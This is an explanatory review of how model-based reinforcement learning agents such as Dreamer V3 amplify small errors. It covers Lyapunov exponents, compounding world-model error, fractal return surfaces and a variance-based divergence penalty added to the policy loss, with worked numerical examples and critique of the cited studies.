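# Stability penalties in model-based reinforcement learning: how learned world models and policies are kept from amplifying small errors

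## World models, imagined rollouts and sensitivity to small changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. The policy is the function that chooses the action from the current state. Training aims to find a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over an episode. Most algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, with γ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

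In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. The agent can then train its policy on imagined rollouts, which are trajectories that the world model predicts. This reduces the real interaction needed, but it also lets small errors grow. The world model takes its own predictions as input, so an error at one step distorts the next prediction. The trained policy may also be fragile, meaning that a tiny disturbance sends the agent onto a quite different course.

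### Dreamer V3

Several proposed penalties against such growth build on the agent Dreamer V3. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The agent consists of three neural networks that train at the same time: the world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates the expected return from a given state.

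The world model's latent state summarises what the model has observed and has two parts. A recurrent network computes the deterministic part, h, from the previous latent state and the previous action. The stochastic part, z, is a random sample from a set of categorical variables. In the model trained in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024), h has 4,096 entries and z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

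The model obtains z in two ways. While the agent interacts with the environment, an encoder takes h and the current observation and outputs a probability distribution over z, called the posterior. An imagined rollout has no observations, so a second network, the dynamics predictor, uses h alone to output a distribution over z, called the prior. Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The loss includes this divergence twice. One term, with weight 1, moves the prior towards the posterior. The other, with weight 0.1, moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to predict. Further terms train the model to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Hafner and colleagues also mix 1 per cent of a uniform distribution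 into both the prior and the posterior, so neither can become fully deterministic and two imagined rollouts from the same starting point generally differ.

The actor and the critic learn from these rollouts. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a real, stored experience. The actor samples an action, the recurrent network updates h, the prior supplies a new z, and the model predicts a reward; then the cycle repeats. The hyperparameter table of the 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, sets the length at 15 steps, and Young and Pugeault used the same value in their experiments. (The running text of both versions gives 16, which fits if the count includes the starting state.)

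Each rollout covers only 15 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so the critic estimates the return after the rollout ends. This estimate makes up most of the total. With a constant reward and the discount factor of 0.99 that Young and Pugeault used, the first 15 steps account for only about 14 per cent of the discounted return.

The actor's loss, written out, is

L(θ) = −Σₜ [ sg((Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)) · log π(aₜ | sₜ) + η · H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

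Here Rₜ is the estimated return of the imagined rollout from step t on, vₜ is the critic's estimate for the same state, and the advantage is Rₜ − vₜ. S is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, which makes tasks with very different reward scales comparable. The symbol sg means that the optimiser treats the advantage as a constant. The first term therefore makes an action more probable if its return was above the critic's estimate, and less probable if it was below. The second term rewards entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, with a weight η of 0.0003, so that the agent keeps exploring.

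This loss has no term for sensitivity. The return term treats two policies the same if they earn the same expected return, even if one recovers from a small push and the other drifts away.

### Two kinds of divergence

The literature often runs together two different things that can diverge.

An imagined rollout can diverge from what the environment would have done. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of simulated driving, measured this gap on 512 stored trajectories by starting the world model from the same real states and feeding it the actions that the agent had taken. Predicted and real latent states stayed close over short horizons and then moved apart, and the error in predicted reward also rose with depth. In these experiments, moderate rollout lengths improved data efficiency, but long ones biased the value estimates.

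How soon this happens depends on the model and the task. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one type of latent world model began to deviate substantially on several robot manipulation trajectories at about step 50, and by step 100 its predictions for the longest tasks were badly corrupted. Another model in that paper, trained differently, drifted less, and longer imagined rollouts gave better policies across the range of lengths tested. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark of isolated physical environments, found exponential error growth in one model that was quite accurate over short horizons, and much flatter growth in three others.

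Prediction errors matter for control because the policy learns from the model's predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner that optimises inside an imperfect model may assign high value to trajectories that would never succeed in reality. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that training on imagined rollouts carries prediction errors into the policy and value updates. The usual defence is to keep rollouts short and start them from real states, as Dreamer V3 does. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) tried a model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, so that it does not have to take its own predictions as input.

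The other divergence is between two real trajectories and involves no world model. Both trajectories come from the same closed loop, the system that the environment and the policy form together, but their starting states differ by a tiny perturbation. They may converge or separate. Young and Pugeault found that trained policies often produce chaotic closed loops, in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region.

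Reducing one divergence does not necessarily reduce the other. A policy trained with an error-free multi-step model could still amplify every disturbance, because the policy loss does not penalize this. Likewise, a policy that damps disturbances does not correct a world model that predicts the wrong reward. This distinction matters for interpreting the penalties because they are added to different losses. Young and Pugeault added theirs to the policy's loss, while Sonigra and Kumar (2026) added theirs to the world model's loss in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, aiming to learn from less data.

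The two are not independent, however. In *SmallWorlds*, the prediction error on one task fell towards the end of the rollout, probably because the spinning object had come to rest. A policy that brings the environment to rest may reduce the world model's prediction error in the same way.

### How fast a gap grows

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate, per step, at which two nearly identical trajectories separate. Young and Pugeault define it as the limit of

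(1/t) · ln( |sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

where s and ŝ are the two trajectories. The initial gap goes to zero first and the time t to infinity afterwards, so the definition concerns gaps that remain small however long one follows them. A negative exponent means that the trajectories converge.

A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction of stretching or shrinking, and their sum is the growth rate of a small volume of states. Young and Pugeault classify a system as chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, and as unstable if both are positive.

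It follows from the definition that a gap d growing by a factor of e^λ per step reaches size D after about ln(D/d)/λ steps. In *Learning to Predict Chaos*, Vejendla (2025) applies this rule to forecasting, with d as the model's one-step error and D as the largest tolerable error, and notes that the forecast can be extended by reducing either the initial error or the exponent. Reducing the exponent is far more effective because d sits inside a logarithm. Making the error ten times smaller adds only 2.3/λ steps, while halving the exponent doubles the horizon.

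Consider a system with a single state variable,

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with the policy u = −kx.

The closed loop multiplies x, and any gap between two trajectories, by 1.1 − k at every step. With k = 0, the policy does nothing and the exponent is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095, so a gap of 0.0001 grows to about 0.012 after 50 steps and reaches 1 after about 97. With k = 0.3, the factor is 0.8 and the exponent is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, so the same gap shrinks to roughly 10⁻⁹ after 50 steps. With k = 0.1, the exponent is zero and the gap stays the same size.

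Under the passive policy, the gap grows only about fourfold in 15 steps, the length of a Dreamer V3 rollout, but more than a hundredfold in 50. A short rollout therefore shows little about how much a disturbance will eventually grow or shrink in the closed loop.

The rule holds only while the gap grows exponentially. In this example the gap can grow without limit, but two walking robots can differ only as much as their ranges of joint positions and speeds allow. In a chaotic system, the gap levels off at roughly the size of the region that the trajectories occupy.

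### Jacobians, Lipschitz constants, spectral radius and contraction

With several state variables, the Jacobian replaces a single number like 1.1 in describing one step. It is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, so a small gap after one step is approximately the Jacobian times the gap before it. Sonigra and Kumar derive it by dividing the change in the output by the distance between two neighbouring input states. As that distance shrinks to zero, the quotient approaches the Jacobian applied to the direction of the displacement.

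The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, over all states and directions. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues, and it sets the long-run rate of growth or decay when the matrix is applied repeatedly.

The spectral radius and the Lipschitz constant can differ widely. The matrix with rows (0.8, 5) and (0, 0.8) has a spectral radius of 0.8, so every gap eventually shrinks toward zero. But its Lipschitz constant is about 5, and a gap that starts in the second variable grows to about ten times its initial size within five steps before it decays. After 50 steps, it is less than 1/200 of its initial size. In a nonlinear system, the Jacobian also changes along the trajectory, and a product of different matrices can grow even if each has a spectral radius below 1.

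Contraction is the property that any two nearby trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate, in some measure of distance. Whether a system contracts can depend on the measure chosen. The matrix above does not contract in ordinary distance, because of its early tenfold growth. If one measures the first variable in units 50 times larger, however, every gap shrinks by at least 10 per cent at every step. Contraction is also stronger than a negative exponent, because the exponent is a long-run average and can be negative even if gaps grow for some stretches.

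The Lipschitz constant also gives the standard bound on prediction error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that a model's accuracy over many steps depends on both its one-step accuracy and its Lipschitz constant L. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form in which a one-step error of at most ε can grow to roughly εLᴴ/(L − 1) after H steps if L is greater than 1. For chaotic dynamics, *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) links this bound to the exponent λ by putting L at approximately e^λ for a time step of length one. That value is a best case because L is a maximum and λ is an average. L can be much larger, as in the matrix above, and the bound is then very pessimistic.

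### Prediction error in the scalar example

The same one-variable system shows how the two divergences can differ. Suppose the world model adds an error of 0.01 to every prediction and the policy is the stabilising one, with k = 0.3. Two real trajectories converge, but an imagined rollout in which the policy reacts to the imagined state does not converge to the real trajectory from the same start. The gap between them approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 and stays there.

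Replaying the recorded real actions through the model instead, as in the *Dreamer-SAC* comparison, prevents the policy from correcting the gap. Each step then multiplies the gap by 1.1 and adds the fresh error, so the gap reaches about 0.3 after 15 steps and almost 12 after 50. A measurement with fixed actions can therefore show rapid drift even when the closed loop of model and policy is stable.

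In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) derives this pattern in general form for one class of error, a model's failure to respect a symmetry of its environment. When the exponent is positive, the horizon over which the error stays tolerable grows only with the logarithm of the tolerance. When it is zero, errors add up linearly. When it is negative, they level off above zero.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks to predict a linear system with three state variables, random actions and adjustable eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues were well inside the unit circle, the prediction error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as they approached 1, and beyond 1 it became too large to compute. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the environment's dynamics affect long-run prediction error more than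 the model's design or training does.

An inaccurate model can also make an unstable closed loop look stable. If the model in the example had learned a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 1.1, the passive policy would look stable in every imagined rollout, with an exponent of −0.05, but would still be unstable in the environment. Wang's experiments suggest that such errors depend strongly on the system. A learned model of the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, reproduced the true exponent to within 1 to 8 per cent. For a related 40-variable system, an ordinary network overestimated the exponent by a factor of about 3.4, while a network with the system's symmetry built in recovered all 40 exponents closely. Wang also examined published checkpoints of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a latent world model. The exponent of the model's own dynamics gave a reliable prediction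 horizon where those dynamics expanded, but not where they contracted, and Wang's method does not certify a horizon for the contracting cases. A stable imagined rollout is therefore weak evidence that the real closed loop is stable, and checking this requires perturbing the environment itself and measuring the result.

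## How much trained policies amplify a small perturbation

Young and Pugeault measured this sensitivity for two model-free reinforcement learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, which learn without a world model, and for Dreamer V3, which uses one. They trained each algorithm three times, with different seeds, on each of seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems with episode returns of at most 1,000. Pointmass and the two Cartpole tasks, in which a moving cart balances a pole or first swings it up, have four state variables. The two-legged Walker, which has to stand, walk or run, and the running Cheetah have 18. The environments are deterministic, so two runs with the same starting state and actions are identical.

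### The Benettin procedure

In a simulation of a chaotic system, the gap between two trajectories soon stops growing, which spoils a direct measurement of the largest Lyapunov exponent. A procedure that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980 avoids this by shrinking the gap again at regular intervals. Young and Pugeault applied it as follows:

1. They drew a starting state and made one perturbed copy for each state variable, at a distance of 0.0001. A cartpole therefore has four copies and a walker 18.
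2. They ran the original and the copies for 10 steps under the same policy.
3. They made the resulting gaps perpendicular to one another and recorded how much each had grown. The first gap keeps its direction, the second loses the part that points along the first, the third loses the parts that point along the first two, and so on.
4. They rescaled every gap to its original size, placed the copies back around the original trajectory and returned to step 2, for 100 rounds or 1,000 steps in all.
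5. For each gap, they averaged the logarithm of the growth per round and divided it by 10. This gives one exponent per state variable.

Without step 3, every gap would turn towards the direction of fastest growth, and all the exponents would come out equal to the largest. The rescaling in step 4 keeps the gaps small. With an exponent of 0.16, for example, a gap grows about fivefold in 10 steps, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, before the next rescaling. Young and Pugeault repeated the procedure for 20 starting states per seed and checked that this was enough for the estimates to settle.

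A single perturbed copy of the system would be enough to find the largest Lyapunov exponent. Young and Pugeault need the other copies to calculate the sum of the exponents, which they use to tell chaotic closed loops from unstable ones. Chaotic systems typically have a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, but these signs don't prove that trajectories stay bounded. For example, a system that multiplies one variable by 1.1 and another by 0.5 at every step has the same signs, but its first variable grows forever. In the walker, joint limits and gravity keep everything bounded except the distance travelled.

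### Exponents of the trained policies

SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on Pointmass and both Cartpole tasks, but Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these simple tasks. Its cartpole kept moving within a high-reward region instead of settling into one position. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic closed loops. The table gives the Dreamer V3 averages, with the last column calculated from the exponent.

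| Task | Return | Largest exponent | Steps for a gap to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 0.0326 | 71 |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 0.0249 | 92 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 0.0149 | 155 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 0.1688 | 14 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 0.1614 | 14 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 | 0.1345 | 17 |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 0.0337 | 68 |

Cheetah Run has more state variables than Pointmass but about the same exponent, so the number of state variables does not determine the sensitivity on its own. A high return does not imply a low exponent either, since Walker Stand has the highest exponent and almost the highest return.

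The result for the simple tasks warrants some caution. Because part of Dreamer V3's latent state is random, two runs could separate even without a perturbation. Young and Pugeault do not say in their description of the procedure how they handled this. Three seeds are also a small sample for estimating exponents as small as 0.015.

A controller that takes no actions, measured for comparison, had a largest Lyapunov exponent of zero in every environment, but its returns were far below those of the trained policies. Low sensitivity to perturbations is therefore not enough to make a policy good, because a policy can achieve it without performing the task. The comparison also shows that the chaos comes from the trained policy's actions, since the same environments are not chaotic without them.

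For a walking robot, zero may also be the lowest possible value of the largest Lyapunov exponent. The measured state includes the robot's horizontal position. On flat ground, a robot that starts a millimetre further along stays a millimetre ahead, unless its policy reacts to its absolute position. Because this gap never closes, the exponent cannot be negative, even if the gait recovers perfectly from every push.

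### Chaotic rewards

Two trajectories can differ greatly and still earn the same reward. Young and Pugeault therefore computed a second exponent from the gap between the trajectories' rewards. It was negative for all three algorithms on the three simple tasks, including Dreamer V3, even though its states diverged on those tasks. It was positive on the Walker and Cheetah tasks.

In one example, Young and Pugeault used a SAC policy to control several walkers that were identical except for the initial torso angle, which they changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The rewards diverged after about 50 steps, and the returns ended up significantly different. For a difference in angle to grow from 0.0005 to 5 degrees in 50 steps, it would need an average exponential growth rate of about 0.18 per step, close to the exponent in the table for Dreamer V3 on the same task.

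They then varied the size of a single initial perturbation while keeping its direction fixed. The return fluctuated strongly with the size, and some runs did very badly, although the policy did well on average.

The average return can stay high because many different movements earn nearly the same reward. If a perturbation changes which foot lands first, the walker may still walk at the right speed, and only some of the diverging trajectories lead to a stumble. Suppose 95 of 100 episodes earn 970 and the other five end in a fall and earn 300. The mean return is still about 937. The interquartile mean, which Young and Pugeault use to compare the algorithms, would be 970 because it drops the best and worst quarters of the results. A policy's reported performance may therefore not reflect its worst case at all.

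Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit this sensitivity by choosing perturbations that steer the agent onto the worst trajectories. They did not carry out such an attack, and their evidence for the size of the possible loss comes from a single SAC example. They propose adding a divergence penalty to Dreamer V3's policy loss to reduce the sensitivity.

### Fractal return surfaces

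The effect of the divergence on the discounted return depends on the discount factor γ. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) derived a threshold for deterministic policies by comparing two trajectories that start a small distance d apart.

After t steps, the gap is at most about d·e^(λt), where λ is the largest exponent. If the reward changes smoothly with the state, the rewards at that step differ by at most a multiple of the gap. Discounting multiplies this by γᵗ, so step t adds at most a multiple of

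d · (γe^λ)ᵗ

to the difference in return. If λ is below −ln γ, the factor γe^λ is below 1 and the sum over all steps is finite. The difference in return is then at most proportional to d, so the return is Lipschitz continuous in the starting state. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.010.

If λ is above the threshold, these terms grow from step to step until the gap reaches its maximum size. Taking that size as 1, this happens after about T = ln(1/d)/λ steps. From then on the rewards may differ by a fixed amount, but discounting has reduced their weight to γᵀ. This weight equals d^α, with

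α = −ln γ / λ.

The difference in return is then at most a multiple of d^α, which means the return is Hölder continuous with exponent α, or Lipschitz continuous if α = 1. If α is below 1, the return surface can be fractal, meaning that it is jagged at every scale and has no slope for an optimiser to follow.

All seven exponents in the table are above 0.010. For Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk, α is about 0.06, so making the perturbation a thousand times smaller reduces the bound on the difference in return by a factor of only about 1.5. On Cartpole Swingup, where α is about 0.67, the same change reduces the bound by a factor of about 100.

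This is only an upper bound. As Wang and colleagues point out, a constant reward gives a smooth return no matter how chaotic the environment is. They also construct an example in which the return does change as d^α, so no better bound holds in general. An exponent above the threshold therefore allows a fractal return surface but does not prove that there is one. This explains how Dreamer V3 can have chaotic states but converging rewards on the simple tasks. Young and Pugeault overstate the theorem when they describe the return as fractal whenever the exponent exceeds the threshold.

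The same bound applies to small changes in the policy's parameters. This was the main concern of Wang and colleagues, because a tiny training update could then change the return greatly. They added random changes of different sizes to the parameters and measured how the variance of the return depended on the size. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the result matched a smooth return. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic dynamics, they estimated α at about 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9. For a one-legged hopper, the return along the tested direction was almost a straight line at a discount factor of 0.8 and jagged at 0.99. They drew the policies' parameters at random, so these experiments do not show how jagged the return is around a trained policy.

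Wang and colleagues also note that the return over a finite number of steps is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. This helps little in practice, because with an exponent of 0.16, the slope of the return after 1,000 steps could be around 10⁷⁰.

### Exploding gradients in imagined rollouts

The growth of small gaps also affects training inside a world model. *PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) studied an agent that learns a probabilistic model of the cartpole swing-up task and improves its policy on imagined three-second (30-step) rollouts.

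One way to improve the policy is to differentiate the predicted return through the whole rollout. The chain rule then multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps. The same product determines how a small perturbation grows, so in a chaotic rollout the gradient grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Parmas and colleagues shifted the policy's parameters along a fixed random direction and computed the gradient from 1,000 rollouts at each point. The estimate was accurate in part of the range, but further along its variance was about 400,000 times larger, so an accurate estimate would have needed about 400 million rollouts. The gradient's direction also became essentially random, which cannot be fixed by clipping, a common remedy that limits the gradient's size.

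A likelihood-ratio gradient, which makes outcomes with high returns more probable without differentiating the return, stayed accurate in the region where differentiation through the rollout failed. In a cartpole task with moderate noise, learning succeeded in 96 per cent of runs with the likelihood-ratio gradient and in 74 per cent with differentiation through the rollout. With very little noise, the likelihood-ratio gradient did worse, succeeding in 57 per cent of runs against 69 per cent, because it depends on comparing varied outcomes.

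Dreamer V3's policy loss is also a likelihood-ratio loss, because the optimiser treats the advantage as a constant. The policy update therefore does not backpropagate through the rollout, where gradients can explode.

Two independent estimates of the expected return's slope agreed, so Parmas and colleagues concluded that the expected return was smooth. This is consistent with the fractal surfaces because Wang and colleagues analysed single deterministic trajectories, while Parmas and colleagues averaged over many random ones, which can smooth out the jaggedness. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) report in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* that later work by Wang's group showed that a policy with random actions smooths the return in this way. They add that in some environments the smoothing also changes the overall shape of the surface, and learning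 fails.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that the probability distribution of returns can vary smoothly with the starting state even if individual trajectories diverge. Their proof requires γK < 1, where K is the largest factor by which a change in the state can shift the distribution of the next state. They acknowledge that this condition fails for chaotic systems that are deterministic and fully observed. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect returns to vary smoothly in the deterministic tasks that Young and Pugeault measured. Adding the same zero-mean noise to every next state would not lower K, because the distance between the average next states would stay the same.

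### Measurements on other tasks and algorithms

Earlier results in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh and Ravindran, 2022) match much of the 2024 result. Ramesh and Ravindran trained SAC and two agents based on an earlier version of Dreamer on seven simulated robots without friction or ground contact. They measured the exponent from the start of an episode until the agent reached its goal, and averaged it over the three agents. The average was negative for a reaching arm, a pendulum and a cartpole, and positive for the acrobot, a related three-link robot and carts with two or three linked poles.

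The sizes of these exponents cannot be compared with those in the table, because Ramesh and Ravindran measured growth per unit of time instead of per step. A positive exponent measured only until the robot reaches the goal does not establish chaos, since the trajectories may converge once the robot balances. Still, the negative average for the cartpole suggests that training on imagined rollouts does not by itself make simple tasks chaotic, although one agent could have a small positive exponent even if the average is negative.

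Ramesh and Ravindran compared two Dreamer-based agents that differed only in the world model. One used an ordinary neural network, and the other used a physics-informed network, which has the equations of mechanics built in. On the pendulum, the ordinary network's predictions over 16 steps had about six times the error of the physics-informed network's, yet both agents earned the same return. On the cart with three poles, the ordinary network had about 13 times the error, and only the agent with the physics-informed network solved the task. Ramesh and Ravindran concluded that model accuracy matters mainly where the closed loop is sensitive to initial conditions.

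*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the largest Lyapunov exponent as typically positive in many continuous-control environments and shows jagged return surfaces in several of them.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence from recurrent policies, which have a memory, in mazes and simple video games. They perturbed the combined state of the environment and the policy's memory and followed the resulting gap for 1,000 steps. The exponents were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for untrained networks. Training made the closed loop less sensitive in these tasks, whereas in the control tasks most trained policies were more sensitive than the do-nothing baseline.

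The difference may lie in the tasks. Li and colleagues let each agent repeat the same task over many episodes and measured the exponent after the agent's behaviour had settled into a cycle. Each new episode resets the environment, which removes any gap in the environment's state and leaves only the gap in the agent's memory. A walker in a single episode of 1,000 steps has no resets to remove a gap in state.

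Walking can also be stable under a learned policy. In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated hopper and a simulated humanoid robot, both controlled by policies trained with reinforcement learning. They recorded the robot's state at each footfall and learned a simplified model that predicts the state at the next one. They used this model to estimate the region of attraction, the set of states from which the robot returns to a regular gait. This estimate predicted the region's boundaries in the full simulation. Because they recorded the robots' positions relative to the foot, a lasting shift along the floor did not count as a failure to recover. The evidence is indirect, since their theory assumes that the full state converges quickly to the simpler set of states that the model describes.

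In *GIFT* (2026), Young and Pugeault studied the question again with a different version of the Control Suite and 100 starting states per policy, computing the exponents from Jacobians. They compared SAC with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), another model-free algorithm, on three Walker and three Humanoid tasks, again with three seeds. All 12 average exponents were positive before any stabilising treatment. For SAC, they ranged from 0.043 on Walker Stand to 0.206 on Humanoid Run. Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos partly to rewards that leave some state variables unconstrained.

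PPO's exponents on the Humanoid tasks were only about 0.01, but its returns there were below 100, so these policies had barely learned the tasks. Like the do-nothing controller, they provide little evidence about whether a capable policy can be insensitive to small perturbations. Walker Stand provides better evidence, because PPO earned a return of 959 there with an exponent of 0.0084, below the threshold of 0.010 for a discount factor of 0.99. At least on this task, a policy can earn a high return without strongly amplifying small perturbations.

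## A divergence penalty in Dreamer V3's policy loss

PPO's policy for Walker Stand combined a high return with a small exponent, although no term in PPO's loss favours low sensitivity. Young and Pugeault tried to produce such policies deliberately by adding a stability penalty to Dreamer V3's policy loss. They call the method Maximal Lyapunov Exponent regularisation and presented it at NeurIPS in December 2024.

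Imagined rollouts from the same starting state differ because the actions and z, the stochastic part of the latent state, are random. The penalty grows with the spread between these rollouts, so training favours policies that keep them close together.

### Computing the penalty

The algorithm starts from one environment state and the corresponding h, the deterministic part of the latent state. Young and Pugeault used three rollouts per starting state (L = 3).

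1. The encoder draws three samples of z, one for each rollout. All three rollouts start with the same h.
2. The policy samples an action for each rollout, and the recurrent network computes the next h from the current h, z and action.
3. The dynamics predictor draws a new z for each rollout, and the decoder, the network that reconstructs observations, predicts the state of the environment.
4. The algorithm calculates the variance of the three predicted states and the variance of the three values of h, and adds both to a running total.
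5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the rollout.

With Sₜ for the three predicted states at step t and Hₜ for the three values of h, the penalty is

L_div(θ) = Σₜ [ Var(Sₜ) + Var(Hₜ) ]

and the new policy loss is

L_policy(θ) = L(θ) + L_div(θ),

where L(θ) is Dreamer V3's ordinary policy loss and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The penalty does not train the world model directly. It can still affect the model, which learns from the experience that the policy collects.

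Suppose the three rollouts predict values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for some state variable. Their mean is 1.2, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 ≈ 0.027. Under a second policy, the rollouts predict 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1. The spread is four times smaller, so the variance is 16 times smaller, about 0.0017. If the two policies have the same return and entropy, the ordinary loss is the same for both, but the new loss is lower for the second.

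The last steps of a rollout contribute most of the sum because the gaps between rollouts compound. For example, suppose three rollouts differ only through their first step and the gaps grow at an exponential rate of 0.1688 per step, which is the exponent of Dreamer V3 on Walker Stand. The last five of the 15 steps then contribute about 82 per cent of the penalty.

Young and Pugeault do not specify how they reduce a vector's variance to a single number. In their model, h has 4,096 entries, while the walker has 18 state variables. If they summed over entries, h could easily outweigh the predicted state, and the penalty would mostly reflect variance in the model's internal numbers. If they averaged over each vector's entries, h and the predicted state would count about equally when the spread per entry was the same.

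The penalty also depends on the units of each observation. A spread of 1 radian per second in a joint's speed adds a variance of 1, but a spread of 0.1 metres in a position adds only 0.01. Fast-moving joints could therefore dominate the penalty even if they matter little for the task. Hafner and colleagues train the decoder to predict vector observations on a logarithmic scale that compresses large values, which would reduce this imbalance if the penalty uses the decoder's output directly.

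Three samples give a rough estimate. For normally distributed predictions, the standard error of a variance estimated from three samples is as large as the variance, and with ten samples it is still about half. Much of this error averages out across a training batch, which has 15 sequences of 64 steps and therefore up to 960 starting states. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that more rollouts would be more accurate, but chose three to keep training time similar to ordinary Dreamer V3's. They give no timings, but the extra work is not trivial. For each starting state, three rollouts of 15 steps require 45 predictions from the recurrent network and 45 from the decoder, which ordinary Dreamer V3 does not need during imagined rollouts.

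### From variance to growth rate

The method's name suggests that it lowers the largest Lyapunov exponent. Young and Pugeault justify this by saying that the variance between rollouts estimates how fast nearby states diverge as the perturbation size approaches zero, but they give no derivation.

There is a simple case in which the argument works. Suppose the three rollouts receive slightly different starting points, with variance v, and no randomness enters afterwards. If every gap grows by a factor of e^λ per step, the variance after t steps is

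Var(Sₜ) = v · e^(2λt).

For a fixed v, a lower variance then means a lower exponent, which equals log(Var(Sₜ)/v)/(2t).

Algorithm 1 differs from this case because each rollout draws a new z and a new action at every step. In the one-variable system from the first section, the closed loop multiplies the state by a factor a at each step. If every step also adds independent noise with variance v, the variance after t steps is

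v · (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(t−1))).

The penalty depends on both the growth factor a and the noise variance v. Summed over 15 steps, it is about 380v for the passive policy (a = 1.1) and about 37v for the stabilising policy (a = 0.8), so stabilising the system reduces it about tenfold. But cutting the noise variance to a tenth reduces the penalty by about as much without changing the exponent.

The variance measures how far apart the rollouts are, while a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they separate. The algorithm does not divide by the size of the initial gap or take a logarithm, both of which are needed to get from the first to the second. It also does not take the limit of a vanishing perturbation. Because z is categorical, the difference between two distinct samples cannot shrink towards zero.

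The penalty depends on both the growth of gaps and the noise, but the growth exponent matters much more in tasks where gaps grow quickly. With exponents as small as those on the Cartpole tasks, gaps hardly grow within 15 steps. In the one-variable formula, raising the exponent from 0.0149 to 0.0235 increases the penalty by only about 9 per cent, and reducing the standard deviation of the noise by less than 5 per cent cancels that increase. Lowering the exponent from 0.1688 to 0.0654 in the same formula cuts the penalty to about a fifth.

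A more direct estimate would compare two imagined rollouts that start a tiny distance apart and use the same random draws, so that any difference between them comes from the initial gap. The discrete z complicates even this, because a tiny change in the probabilities occasionally changes a variable's sampled value.

### Action noise, latent noise and model uncertainty

Training can lower the penalty by making the policy less random. The entropy term in Dreamer V3's loss discourages this, but its weight is only 0.0003. Suppose a = 1, the noise comes entirely from one action with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The penalty over 15 steps is then about 1.2. Halving the standard deviation reduces it by 0.9, to about 0.3. If the action is normally distributed, this also lowers the entropy at each step by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the entropy term falls by only 15 × 0.0003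 × 0.69 ≈ 0.003 in total. Unless the implementation sets a lower limit on the action noise, or the return term offsets this effect, the penalty could outweigh the incentive to explore.

Less exploration could in turn reduce return on tasks where good behaviour is hard to discover. Young and Pugeault do not report the entropy of the trained policies or compare their penalty with simply lowering the entropy weight. That comparison would show how much of the effect comes from making actions less random.

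Lower entropy would also lower the measured exponent if each trajectory drew its own random actions, because the noise itself would separate the trajectories. However, gaps grew only about fivefold between rescalings even on Walker Stand, and independent random actions would probably open much wider gaps. Young and Pugeault therefore most likely removed the randomness or used the same random draws in all copies. In that case, a less noisy policy has a lower exponent only if training also changes how its actions depend on the state. That change could instead raise the exponent, because a policy that trains with less noise gets less practice in recovering from its own disturbances.

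The policy has no such direct control over the randomness of z. Even if the network were certain of all 32 variables in z, the 1 per cent uniform mixture in the prior would give each variable a chance of about 1 per cent of taking a different value from the one predicted. About 27 per cent of samples of z would contain at least one such value.

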